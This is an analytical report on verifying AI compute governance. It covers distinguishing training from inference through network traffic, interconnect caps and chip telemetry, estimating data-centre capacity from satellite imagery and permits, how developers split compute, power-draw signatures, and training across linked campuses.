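In the experiment, the text model ran on a single node, so almost no data had to cross the link between nodes. Many production models are too large for one node. Scher and Thiergart note that the largest Llama 3 model does not fit on a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision. If an operator splits the model between two layers and puts each half on its own server, every token crosses the link as a list of 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. At 5,000 tokens per second, the rate Meta reported for reading prompts on 16 chips, the link carries about 160 MB/s. The spikes in the low-communication training run were about that size, so a monitor measuring traffic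 on this link would misclassify a chatbot as a training run.

Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 are spread over even more servers. They contain many separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Operators put the experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel to other chips and back at every layer that has experts. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek served its models with groups of four servers that processed prompts and groups of 18 servers that generated answers. With eight chips per server, each 18-server group has 144 chips, which exchange data constantly.

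Inference uses the same equipment as training. Cankaya describes a Supermicro unit with 256 H100 or H200 chips in 32 servers as typical for both purposes. Its fast internal network carries gradients in training and the intermediate results of a model split over many chips in inference. Suppliers also build these networks for uses other than training. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) presents a Broadcom network card for AI and scientific computing generally that transfers 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. Two such cards could carry the average gradient traffic of the 72-chip node in the DeepSeek-R1 estimate if the exchange were spread evenly over each step.

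The network of a large inference cluster would look like a training network, at least within groups of a few hundred chips. A training run also needs fast links between all the groups, while an inference service could manage with slow ones. An operator certain it would never train models there could save money by leaving out the upper layers of fast switches, but would lose the option of training at the site later.

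How strongly a fast site-wide network suggests training depends on how many innocent sites go without one. If half of the innocent sites had such a network, instead of the 15% in the earlier invented example, finding one would raise the chance of training from 10% to 17% rather than to 40%.

Traffic measured inside a site is much better evidence of training than installed capacity is, provided that it is measured at the boundary of a complete copy of the model. Training sends gradients across that boundary, while inference sends little more than tokens. Heavy traffic within a copy could come from either.

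An inspector needs to know where that boundary is, and the operator decides how to divide the model. When some servers process prompts and others generate answers, the first group has to send the second its intermediate results, known as the key-value cache. These are far larger than the tokens themselves, so the boundary has to enclose both groups. The July experiment did not cover this arrangement.

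### Interconnect limits

An agreement could make configuration informative by requiring operators to give up capacity that inference does not need. For example, an interconnect limit would cap traffic between nodes at a rate high enough for tokens but too low for gradients. Almost no innocent inference site would then have a fast link between nodes, so finding one would be strong evidence of a violation.

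The proposal began with the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group of chips whose makers authorise them to connect only with one another, with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes and shut down if they find any. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which every chip has a cryptographic identity and connects to only as many others as a regulator permits. They leave open how large a group should be and how an operator could replace broken chips, which is regularly necessary in a large cluster.

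Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction from the chips to the network equipment so that it could apply to chips already in use. A physical switch on each node allows either normal speed, for example 400 gigabits per second, or only about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and security cameras monitor the switch's position without access to the operator's code, data or models, which makes the method easier to accept. The operator could also quickly reverse the restriction on leaving the agreement.

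A Llama-sized training run using low-communication methods would need 13 MB/s per 128-chip node. Their example cap of 1 megabit per second, or 125 kB/s, would slow such a run about a hundredfold but still exceed the 85 kB/s that inference needed in their calculation. They also checked whether an operator could split one very deep model into 128 pieces and pass results from node to node. The cap would limit that run to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 at about 2.6 million tokens per second.

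Each node could still train models small enough for its own chips. Under the same assumptions as the earlier 100,000-chip example, 128 chips would perform about 4e23 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 1/780 of what the whole cluster could do as one machine.

The margin between inference and training has since become uncomfortably small. The DeepSeek-R1 estimate of 1.4 MB/s for inference is 11 times the 2024 cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a range of 1 to 10 megabits per second, but even the top of that range, 1.25 MB/s, is slightly below their own estimate for a 72-chip node. At 1.25 MB/s, the low-communication run would also be only about ten times slower, instead of a hundred times. Compressing the tokens would restore the margin. Scher and Thiergart think a token could take less than one bit, compared with the 17 bits in their calculation.

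Loading models is another practical difficulty. At 125 kB/s, the largest Llama 3 model would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to full speed perhaps once every 48 hours, but an operator could also use that time to exchange gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing new models through a server that the inspector trusts. They also note that a model load travels in only one direction, unlike training traffic.

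The limit becomes less useful as manufacturers build larger groups of chips with fast internal links. Cankaya notes that Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in one group, and that a whole frontier training run could fit inside it. An inspector who metered only the links between groups would see nothing unusual.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that an actor who compromised a few devices might use them to carry averaged gradients between nodes, which would be cheaper than tampering with every chip. They also expect better distributed training to weaken the mechanism, as does *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes the mechanism's benefits as modest in the near term and increasingly doubtful after that.

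Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering group, built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of a single tray of chips. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give no performance figures for the prototype, but separate hardware would at least address the main weakness of their own software monitor.

### Readings from the chips themselves

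Training also uses the chips differently. Each training step includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, while inference uses only forward passes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers that distinguished between AI workloads with ten different model architectures with 95% accuracy, but cautions that the result might not hold for frontier systems in production. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how to reliably distinguish training, inference and other computing as an open question.

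In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether chip readings can reveal training that operators try to hide. Once per second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were training runs, and they disguised 421 of those as something else. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to recognise training.

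The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other workloads, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 32. If an analyst initially saw a 10% chance that a chip was training, a positive result would raise that to 78% and a negative result would lower it to about 0.1%.

Accuracy fell when Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each family of disguises after withholding that family from its training data. It averaged 92.2% over all 20 families, but detection was below 90% for five of them, and accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%. If the classifier caught only 43% of disguised runs and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a positive result would still have a likelihood ratio of 14. A negative result would be weak evidence against training, lowering a 10% chance only to 6%. These hard cases therefore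 matter more than the average to an inspector who wants to rule out training at a site.

The classifier also has to be trained on the right kind of chip. Versions trained on one model of data-centre chip were consistently more than 90% accurate on other data-centre chips, but versions trained on consumer chips were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

A positive result shows that a chip is training something, which could be a small research model. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in a run. To find frontier training, an inspector would need similar results from thousands of chips at once and some sign that the chips were training the same model. O'Gara and colleagues list the number of chips, steady use near peak speed and characteristic communication patterns as possible signs of a frontier run. Traffic measurements would show the communication patterns.

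### Who controls the meter

An owner of chips can alter the readings from them, unlike a customer who rents them from a cloud provider. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume protected hardware that prevents the owner from switching off or falsifying the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that would work without trusted chips or firmware. These measurements indicate that a chip is computing, but that is not enough for an inspector to identify training.

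A network tap copies the traffic from a cable to equipment that the inspector controls, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on the owner's software. Cankaya estimates that taps on all connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, while taps on the optical links of the fast internal network would cost between 0.2% and 1.5%. The internal links carry so much data that the inspector could record only random samples. Many of the newest systems also use copper cables inside the rack, which passive splitters can't tap because they work only on optical fibre.

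*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device for the cheaper position at the edge of the site. It would record a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, and an inspector could later check the fingerprints against the work the operator had declared. The device would not record gradients that stay inside the building. It is meant to make it infeasible for an operator to send the results of an undeclared run out through the monitored cables unnoticed.

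## What large AI sites reveal from outside and what they are used for

Taps and meters work only where the operator lets inspectors in. Without that access, outsiders have satellite images, permit files, grid records and company statements. These are often enough to estimate a large site's computing capacity to within a factor of two. They reveal very little about what the chips are computing, and financial disclosures from 2026 indicate that most of that computing is not for frontier training runs.

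### From fans to chips

Epoch AI keeps public records of the largest AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how its analysts compile them. One well-documented example is Stargate Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle.

Analysts usually learn of a site from a company announcement or the news, and occasionally find one by accident. Analysts looking for a Meta site in Ohio, for example, found two others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, except that it has cooling units on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI considers the cooling equipment especially hard to hide, since chips worth billions of dollars would overheat without it.

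Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse, but they are frequent enough to show when builders cleared the land and put the roofs on. Analysts buy sharper commercial images, ideally with 30 centimetres or less per pixel, to see the cooling equipment. At Abilene, these show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which analysts identified as air-cooled chillers.

The number of fans leads to an estimate of power. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating the number and size of the fans to the heat a unit can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so

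IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is the maximum that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of site power to IT power at full load. Epoch assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about the site.

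Epoch checked the cooling model against a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion (3 gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton).

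Permits also provide independent evidence. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air-quality permit that lists the number of generators and the power of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Applications for gas turbines may include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. Grid operators publish some information too. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported requests for large new loads in 2024, many of them for data centres.

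Epoch had six estimates of total power per building at Abilene, some from reported figures and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

In the last step, analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the rated power of one chip and by an overhead for the other hardware. This is the reverse of the earlier calculation for 100,000 H100s. If Epoch doesn't know which chips a site has, it assumes they are the types the owner was acquiring about three months earlier.

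Eight buildings at 147 megawatts each make 1,176 megawatts for Abilene as a whole. Epoch AI lists its IT power as 824 megawatts, which is lower by a factor of 1.4. The chips are Nvidia B200s, which draw up to 1,200 watts each in the servers used there. With Epoch's overhead of 1.74, the calculation is

824,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 395,000 chips.

A B200 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the site has roughly a million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figure is 1,019,000.

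### Errors and gaps in the estimates

Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, that would mean between about 590 and 1,150 megawatts. Product specifications suggest that cooling capacity could differ from the model's prediction by a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Errors have been smaller in practice, with predictions nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity and between 77% and 118% of the reference value in others. But Epoch adjusted the model using those reference values, so the comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy at a new site.

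Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

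Professional analysts disagree about individual sites. Epoch projected that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026* by datacenterrichness.

The type of chip matters more than any of this for estimating a site's compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Abilene has about 1,240 per megawatt. An analyst who measured Abilene's power perfectly but assumed it used Huawei chips would underestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6.

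The method also works in China, as at Horinger, though with less evidence. Epoch lists satellite images, its cooling model, company disclosures and chip data as its sources for that site. For Google's site in Omaha, it could also use regulatory filings. Where permits are not public, analysts lose one of their best sources on future construction and have fewer ways to catch a mistake about the cooling.

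Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. The sites it misses are probably mostly smaller ones, because those under 100 megawatts get less news coverage and are harder to spot. The method is therefore much better for finding the largest clusters than for counting all the chips a country has.

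### The largest site and the world total

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, New Carlisle had the most power in November 2026. Colossus 2, built in Memphis by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had the most compute, because its chips do more work per watt.

| Site | Chip owner | Listed users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
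| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | probably Google DeepMind | under 473 MW | 637,000 |

The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Some changes reflect revisions to the data rather than new construction. In its June 2026 data, Epoch credited Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Prometheus is missing from the later top five, even though the lowest entry has only 637,000, so Epoch must have lowered its estimate or redrawn the site's boundaries.

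Epoch treats buildings as one data centre if they share a chip owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart, even if no network connects them. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the size of any single cluster at a site.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of AI chips worldwide by adding up shipments by the five main designers, using company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. Most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold either side of the central estimate. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to install. New Carlisle, then the largest site, had about 470,000, or 3% of the operating total. The 300,000 it had the previous summer would have been under 2% of that total.

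Epoch's own figures allow a rough update. The 96 sites it covers have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Google's Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and the first four sites in the table average 1,080. At those rates, the 96 sites would hold 13 to 16 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of the world's operating compute, the total in late 2026 is around 30 million, and Colossus 2 has 3 to 4% of it. Given Epoch's interval for that percentage, the total could be from 16 to 54 million, and Colossus 2's share from 2 to 7%.

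Under the assumptions of the earlier 100,000-chip example, 30 million chips could perform 9e28 FLOP in 100 days, but a single training run of that size would need every AI chip in the world. Colossus 2 could perform about 3.4e27 FLOP in the same time, and one company could attempt that run there if all the site's chips share a suitable network.

An observer also can't infer from the world total who has the chips. Epoch AI calculated that five cloud and internet companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, but much of it served outside customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the compute in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, so a count based on ownership would miss almost all of their compute.

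The gap between the two kinds of evidence is narrower for a single developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The largest site available to OpenAI, Fairwater Atlanta, had about 370,000 and was shared with Microsoft. Over 100 days, the limit would be about 5.3e27 FLOP based on OpenAI's total and 1.1e27 based on that site. The correct limit depends on whether OpenAI could have joined several sites into one cluster.

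### How developers divide their compute

A site's capacity sets the size of the run it could host, but a developer also needs chips to serve its users and to try out ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined how much goes into final training runs, meaning the runs that produce a released model. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending on research and development (R&D) compute from the documents that the companies published before their stock market listings. They then estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP in each model:

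cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They assumed 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00. The OpenAI figure comes from earlier work by Epoch, based on media reports.

| Developer and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
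| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is less certain than the others because a single video model accounts for about 40% of its training cost. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12%, though that is probably too low. The companies spent the rest of their R&D budgets on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models they never released.

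These are shares of spending. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

Much of the remaining compute goes to serving users. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total compute in 2025.

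Anthropic's IPO prospectus allows a similar estimate for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, and free access took at most another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. If final training runs took 10% to 23% of this 66%, as at the three developers in the table, they used 7% to 15% of the total.

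Even the research share includes a good deal of inference. Anthropic counts its staff's use of Claude models in their own work as internal use. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also consists largely of generating answers. An outsider therefore can't assume that two thirds of Anthropic's chips were exchanging gradients.

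### Which sites train and which serve users

SpaceXAI trained Grok-3, a frontier model, at Colossus 1, its older site in Memphis. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company, has since leased the site to Anthropic, a competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a series of deals for SpaceX's Nvidia chips from May 2026 onwards, and Epoch now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. Epoch's estimate of the site's capacity was 280,000 H100-equivalents in both February and May 2026, so the change of tenant did not affect the quantity that can be estimated from outside.

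The Meta building with 24,000 H100s, where the company trained Llama 3, is another confirmed case, though it would now be a small site.

Very large sites that a developer built mainly to serve users are much harder to name. Owners announce power and chip counts because investors care about them, but they seldom disclose what each site runs. Epoch's records list a site's owner and user where known, but don't divide its work between training and inference. Epoch marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user at Omaha, and its June data list no user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which had 473 megawatts by November.

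A site may not keep the same use for long. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, and has built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip from any of several cloud providers. A site might therefore serve customers during a busy week and run experiments the next. Anthropic also told investors that customer demand consistently exceeded its available compute, so a chip that finishes one kind of work is likely to be given another kind immediately.

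Some large developers may still dedicate certain sites to training and others to serving. An outsider would need to learn this from the developer, since both kinds of site need the same cooling and power.

### How often a large cluster would be a false alarm

An analyst who flags every site with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the earlier example cluster, would flag more than twenty sites, according to Epoch's June 2026 data.

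The way developers divide their compute gives a rough idea of how many large sites would be used for training at any one time. This estimate assumes that a developer carries out all its final runs at its largest site, one after another, and that each run fills the site. OpenAI's final runs took about 5% of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 87,000 running all year. They would occupy Fairwater Atlanta, which has 370,000, for about 12 weeks. Anthropic's final runs, at 7 to 15% of 1.19 million, would occupy New Carlisle, which has 470,000, for 9 to 20 weeks.

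On these assumptions, a developer's largest site spends roughly 20 to 40% of the year on final runs. Assuming that such a site is doing a final run at a given moment would be wrong 60 to 80% of the time, even though these are the most likely sites. If five such developers each spend about a quarter of the year on final runs, only one or two sites in the world are doing one at a given moment. Assuming that any site above 100,000 H100-equivalents is doing a final run would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

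The result depends on how developers use their sites. A run that filled only half of a site would take twice as long, so the site would be training for up to 80% of the year and false alarms would be rarer. Spreading one run over several linked campuses would also increase the number of sites involved. Other assumptions make the alarm look more reliable than it is. Many final runs produce small models far from the frontier, and counting only the largest would leave fewer true cases. The calculation also combines a year's spending with the capacity at the end of the year, and it applies OpenAI's 2024 share for final runs to later years and to Anthropic.

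The size of a large site is far better evidence that a developer will be able to train a frontier model than that the developer is training one now. A site that is probably not doing a final training run today may well do one within the next year.

Knowing who uses a site also helps an analyst identify a final training run more than a better estimate of the site's size does. Perhaps one in twenty sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents is doing a final training run, while the chance is closer to one in four for the largest site of a leading developer. Most of that improvement comes from contracts and company statements, since Nusajaya would look as impressive as Fairwater Atlanta in a satellite image.

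### Power draw during training

An observer might learn more from a site's electricity use if they could follow it second by second. Chips draw more power while they compute than while they wait for data. In a synchronized training run, they all compute and wait at about the same time, so the whole site's load can rise and fall with each training step.

A service that answers users has no such common rhythm. If 1,000 groups of chips each vary in power by 30% around their average, the total varies by the full 30% when they move together but by only about 1% (30% divided by the square root of 1,000) when they vary independently, because most of the changes cancel out. Inference power does vary more slowly over the day, because people ask more questions at some times than at others.

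Meta reported that while it was training Llama 3, tens of thousands of chips could raise or lower their power consumption at the same moment, for instance when they all waited for a data exchange or for the run to save its progress, or when the whole job started or stopped. The data centre's power draw then changed almost instantly by tens of megawatts, which Meta described as stretching the limits of the power grid. The job used about 16,000 H100s, whose servers and cooling needed roughly 25 megawatts in total, so the largest swings must have involved most of the cluster. Power draw varies less from step to step in runs that overlap communication with computation.

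A regular 50-megawatt swing in a large site's load would mean that tens of thousands of chips were working on the same job, because one small experiment cannot move the load that much. An observer could not learn this from the site's total chip count or capacity. The time between swings could also help distinguish training from industrial loads, or from a scientific simulation with a different rhythm.

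Few outsiders could take such a reading. Satellites pass too rarely, and thermal images show heat that buildings and cooling water have stored for some time, so they can confirm that a site is running but not that it is pausing every few seconds. Billing meters commonly record averages over 15 or 30 minutes, which hide individual training steps. A run with six-second steps completes 150 of them in 15 minutes. Grid companies have sensors at some substations that take dozens of readings a second, and a government could demand those records for sites on its own territory. A foreign observer would have to obtain them covertly, or measure small voltage changes on a line close to the site and separate them from changes caused by other customers.

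Operators also have good reason to remove the swings in power use, whether or not they have anything to hide. Sudden changes of load can disturb the voltage for neighbours and put mechanical stress on generators. Operators can give chips throwaway calculations while they wait, which wastes electricity but keeps the load steady. Some newer chips can hold their consumption above a minimum and limit how fast it changes. Capacitors in the power supplies, or batteries elsewhere on the site, can store energy during the pauses and release it when the chips resume computing.

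These swings involve little energy. If a site's draw falls by 50 megawatts for three seconds, the shortfall is 150 megajoules, or 42 kilowatt-hours. Many electric car batteries hold more than that, although the equipment on the site has to absorb and release the energy much faster than a car battery could. Hiding the swings therefore costs little compared with a data centre worth billions of dollars. A strong, regular swing would be good evidence of a large synchronized job, but its absence would be weak evidence against one, and such swings become less likely to be visible as more sites install smoothing for ordinary reasons.

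Longer interruptions are harder to smooth with equipment designed for a few seconds. Meta counted 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, in 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining. Training was still productive more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. Some would show up in 15-minute meter readings as sudden drops at irregular times of day and night. Covering a 50-megawatt drop for 17 minutes takes about 14 megawatt-hours, which would require several container-sized batteries. An operator could avoid buying batteries by starting other work on the idle chips, which a company with a shared pool of compute would want to do anyway.

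Average power over days or weeks reveals even less about training. Epoch reports that AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A level load around the clock might come from a training run, a service with customers in every time zone, or a developer that serves users by day and runs experiments on the same chips at night.

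## Training one model across several linked campuses

Power readings and satellite images of one site miss any part of a training run that takes place elsewhere. In the earlier example of a Llama-sized run split between two cities, the chips were idle over 99% of the time because a single 10-gigabit-per-second line joined the two halves. A large developer can lay or lease fibre that carries thousands of times as much, then spread copies of a model over several campuses and still have them all exchange gradients at every step, as they would in one building.

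### Runs and links so far

Google has trained released models across more than one data centre. It trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on pods of 4,096 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google split the model among chips within each pod, but not between pods, so the pods had to exchange only gradients, and its network was fast enough for that. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar run across several pods of 8,960 newer chips each.

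*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput, the share of normal training speed left after time lost to faults, of 97% for the first Gemini generation and 93% for Gemini 2.5. The distance between campuses may not explain the drop, since the later run was larger and hardware failed several times an hour.

Google has not disclosed how far apart the data centres were, and they may have been neighbouring buildings. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests that Gemini 2.5 was probably trained in two to four buildings close together, perhaps all in New Albany, Ohio. It assumes a run of 5e25 to 5e26 FLOP over 100 days, which would take 2 to 20 pods and 20 to 200 megawatts. It also assumes that the chip's peak speed is 918 trillion operations per second, but Jouppi and colleagues list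 459 trillion. At the lower speed, the run would need twice as many pods and twice the power, which makes a single campus somewhat less certain.

Patel and colleagues inferred from Google's construction that the company was preparing to train models across whole regions. Three of its sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth is 50 miles away in Lincoln. Patel and colleagues expected the four sites to form a gigawatt training cluster by 2026. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI also used several data centres for GPT-4.5, though the distances between them are undisclosed.

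In a published test of its training software, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips at one site, and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites are about 1,000 km apart, and a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%.

The chips at each site first combined their gradients, so only the combined result had to cross the long link. It crossed in pieces while the chips were still computing, which hid most of the delay. The test used less than a fifth as many chips as the Llama 3 run, and Nvidia did not report the link's capacity.

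Microsoft has linked much larger sites. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta as parts of one system that can work on a single training job. The sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft announced the link in November 2025 but finished the first Wisconsin data centre only around June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* confirms that the Wisconsin site is now connected to the one in Georgia. Microsoft has not named a model trained across both.

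Other companies announced links between sites in 2026. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer that joins buildings and regions and carries 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions (a petabit is a million gigabits). Vahdat and Lohmeyer claim in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (2026) that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. A million chips would fill at least eight such data centres. Neither company reported a training run on this scale.

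WhiteFiber (2026), a much smaller company, joined two data centres over 83 km of dark fibre, which is unused cable already in the ground. It measured 111.2 terabits (0.11 petabits) per second and called the work R&D testing. On the same day, its supplier, DriveNets (2026), announced the link as a commercial deployment, although they had validated it with one rack of chips at each site.

### Epoch's design for a 10-gigawatt run

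None of these cases shows whether the method would work for a run far larger than today's, but Epoch AI has analyzed a hypothetical one.

1. Power: Epoch looked for gas power stations in the eastern United States that are idle much of the time. It found 23 with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, or 10 gigawatts in total, and imagined a data centre beside each. It does not expect these particular stations to be available, but uses them to show how much spare power there is.
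2. Chips: Ten gigawatts can run about 51,000 racks of 72 Nvidia chips, or 3.7 million chips. At 30% utilization they would perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest run at the time.
3. Model: A run of this size could train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. Only 4 trillion parameters would be active for any one token.
4. Time per step: Epoch estimates that batches stop being worth enlarging at about 1.1 billion tokens. The run would then take 1.8 million steps, and 100 days divided by 1.8 million is 4.8 seconds.
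5. Target: To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites must complete each exchange of gradients in about 250 milliseconds.
6. Latency: A ring of fibre 4,800 km long joins the sites. They pass partial sums around it in both directions, and one circuit is enough to give every site the total. Light in fibre needs 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for the ring. The switches add less than one millisecond.
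7. Bandwidth: At 16 bits per gradient, each link has to carry about 1.15 petabits per step. A link of 6 petabits per second does this in 190 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.
8. Cost: Laying the fibre costs about $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch allows for building the data centres. The racks would cost another $150 billion.

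Latency would rule out tensor parallelism over such distances but not data parallelism, which needs only one exchange per step. A 24-millisecond delay is small compared with 4.8 seconds of computing.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but on land a developer can reach that capacity by adding fibre. Digging makes up most of a route's cost, at about $53,000 per kilometre, while the 120 fibre pairs in Epoch's design cost only $6,700 per kilometre. Meta's planned links between regions would carry several times more than 6 petabits per second.

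### What the result depends on

Epoch assumed that the chips do no computation during an exchange, which is pessimistic because Nvidia overlapped computation with exchanges. The table keeps that assumption and changes one of the others at a time.

| Change to the design | Computing per step | Exchange per step | Time added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Ring twice as long | 4.8 s | 0.24 s | 5% |
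| Links of 1 petabit per second | 4.8 s | 1.18 s | 25% |
| Larger model, less training data | 10.6 s | 0.99 s | 9% |
| Batches of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 80% |

Bandwidth affects training time more than distance does, and doubling the distance makes almost no difference. Patel and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect 1 petabit per second between regions. At that speed, the run would take a quarter longer unless the chips kept computing while they exchanged data. The fourth row assumes the same total compute but 20 training tokens per active parameter instead of 500, which makes the model five times as large. Doubling the capacity of the links would bring the delay back to about 5%.

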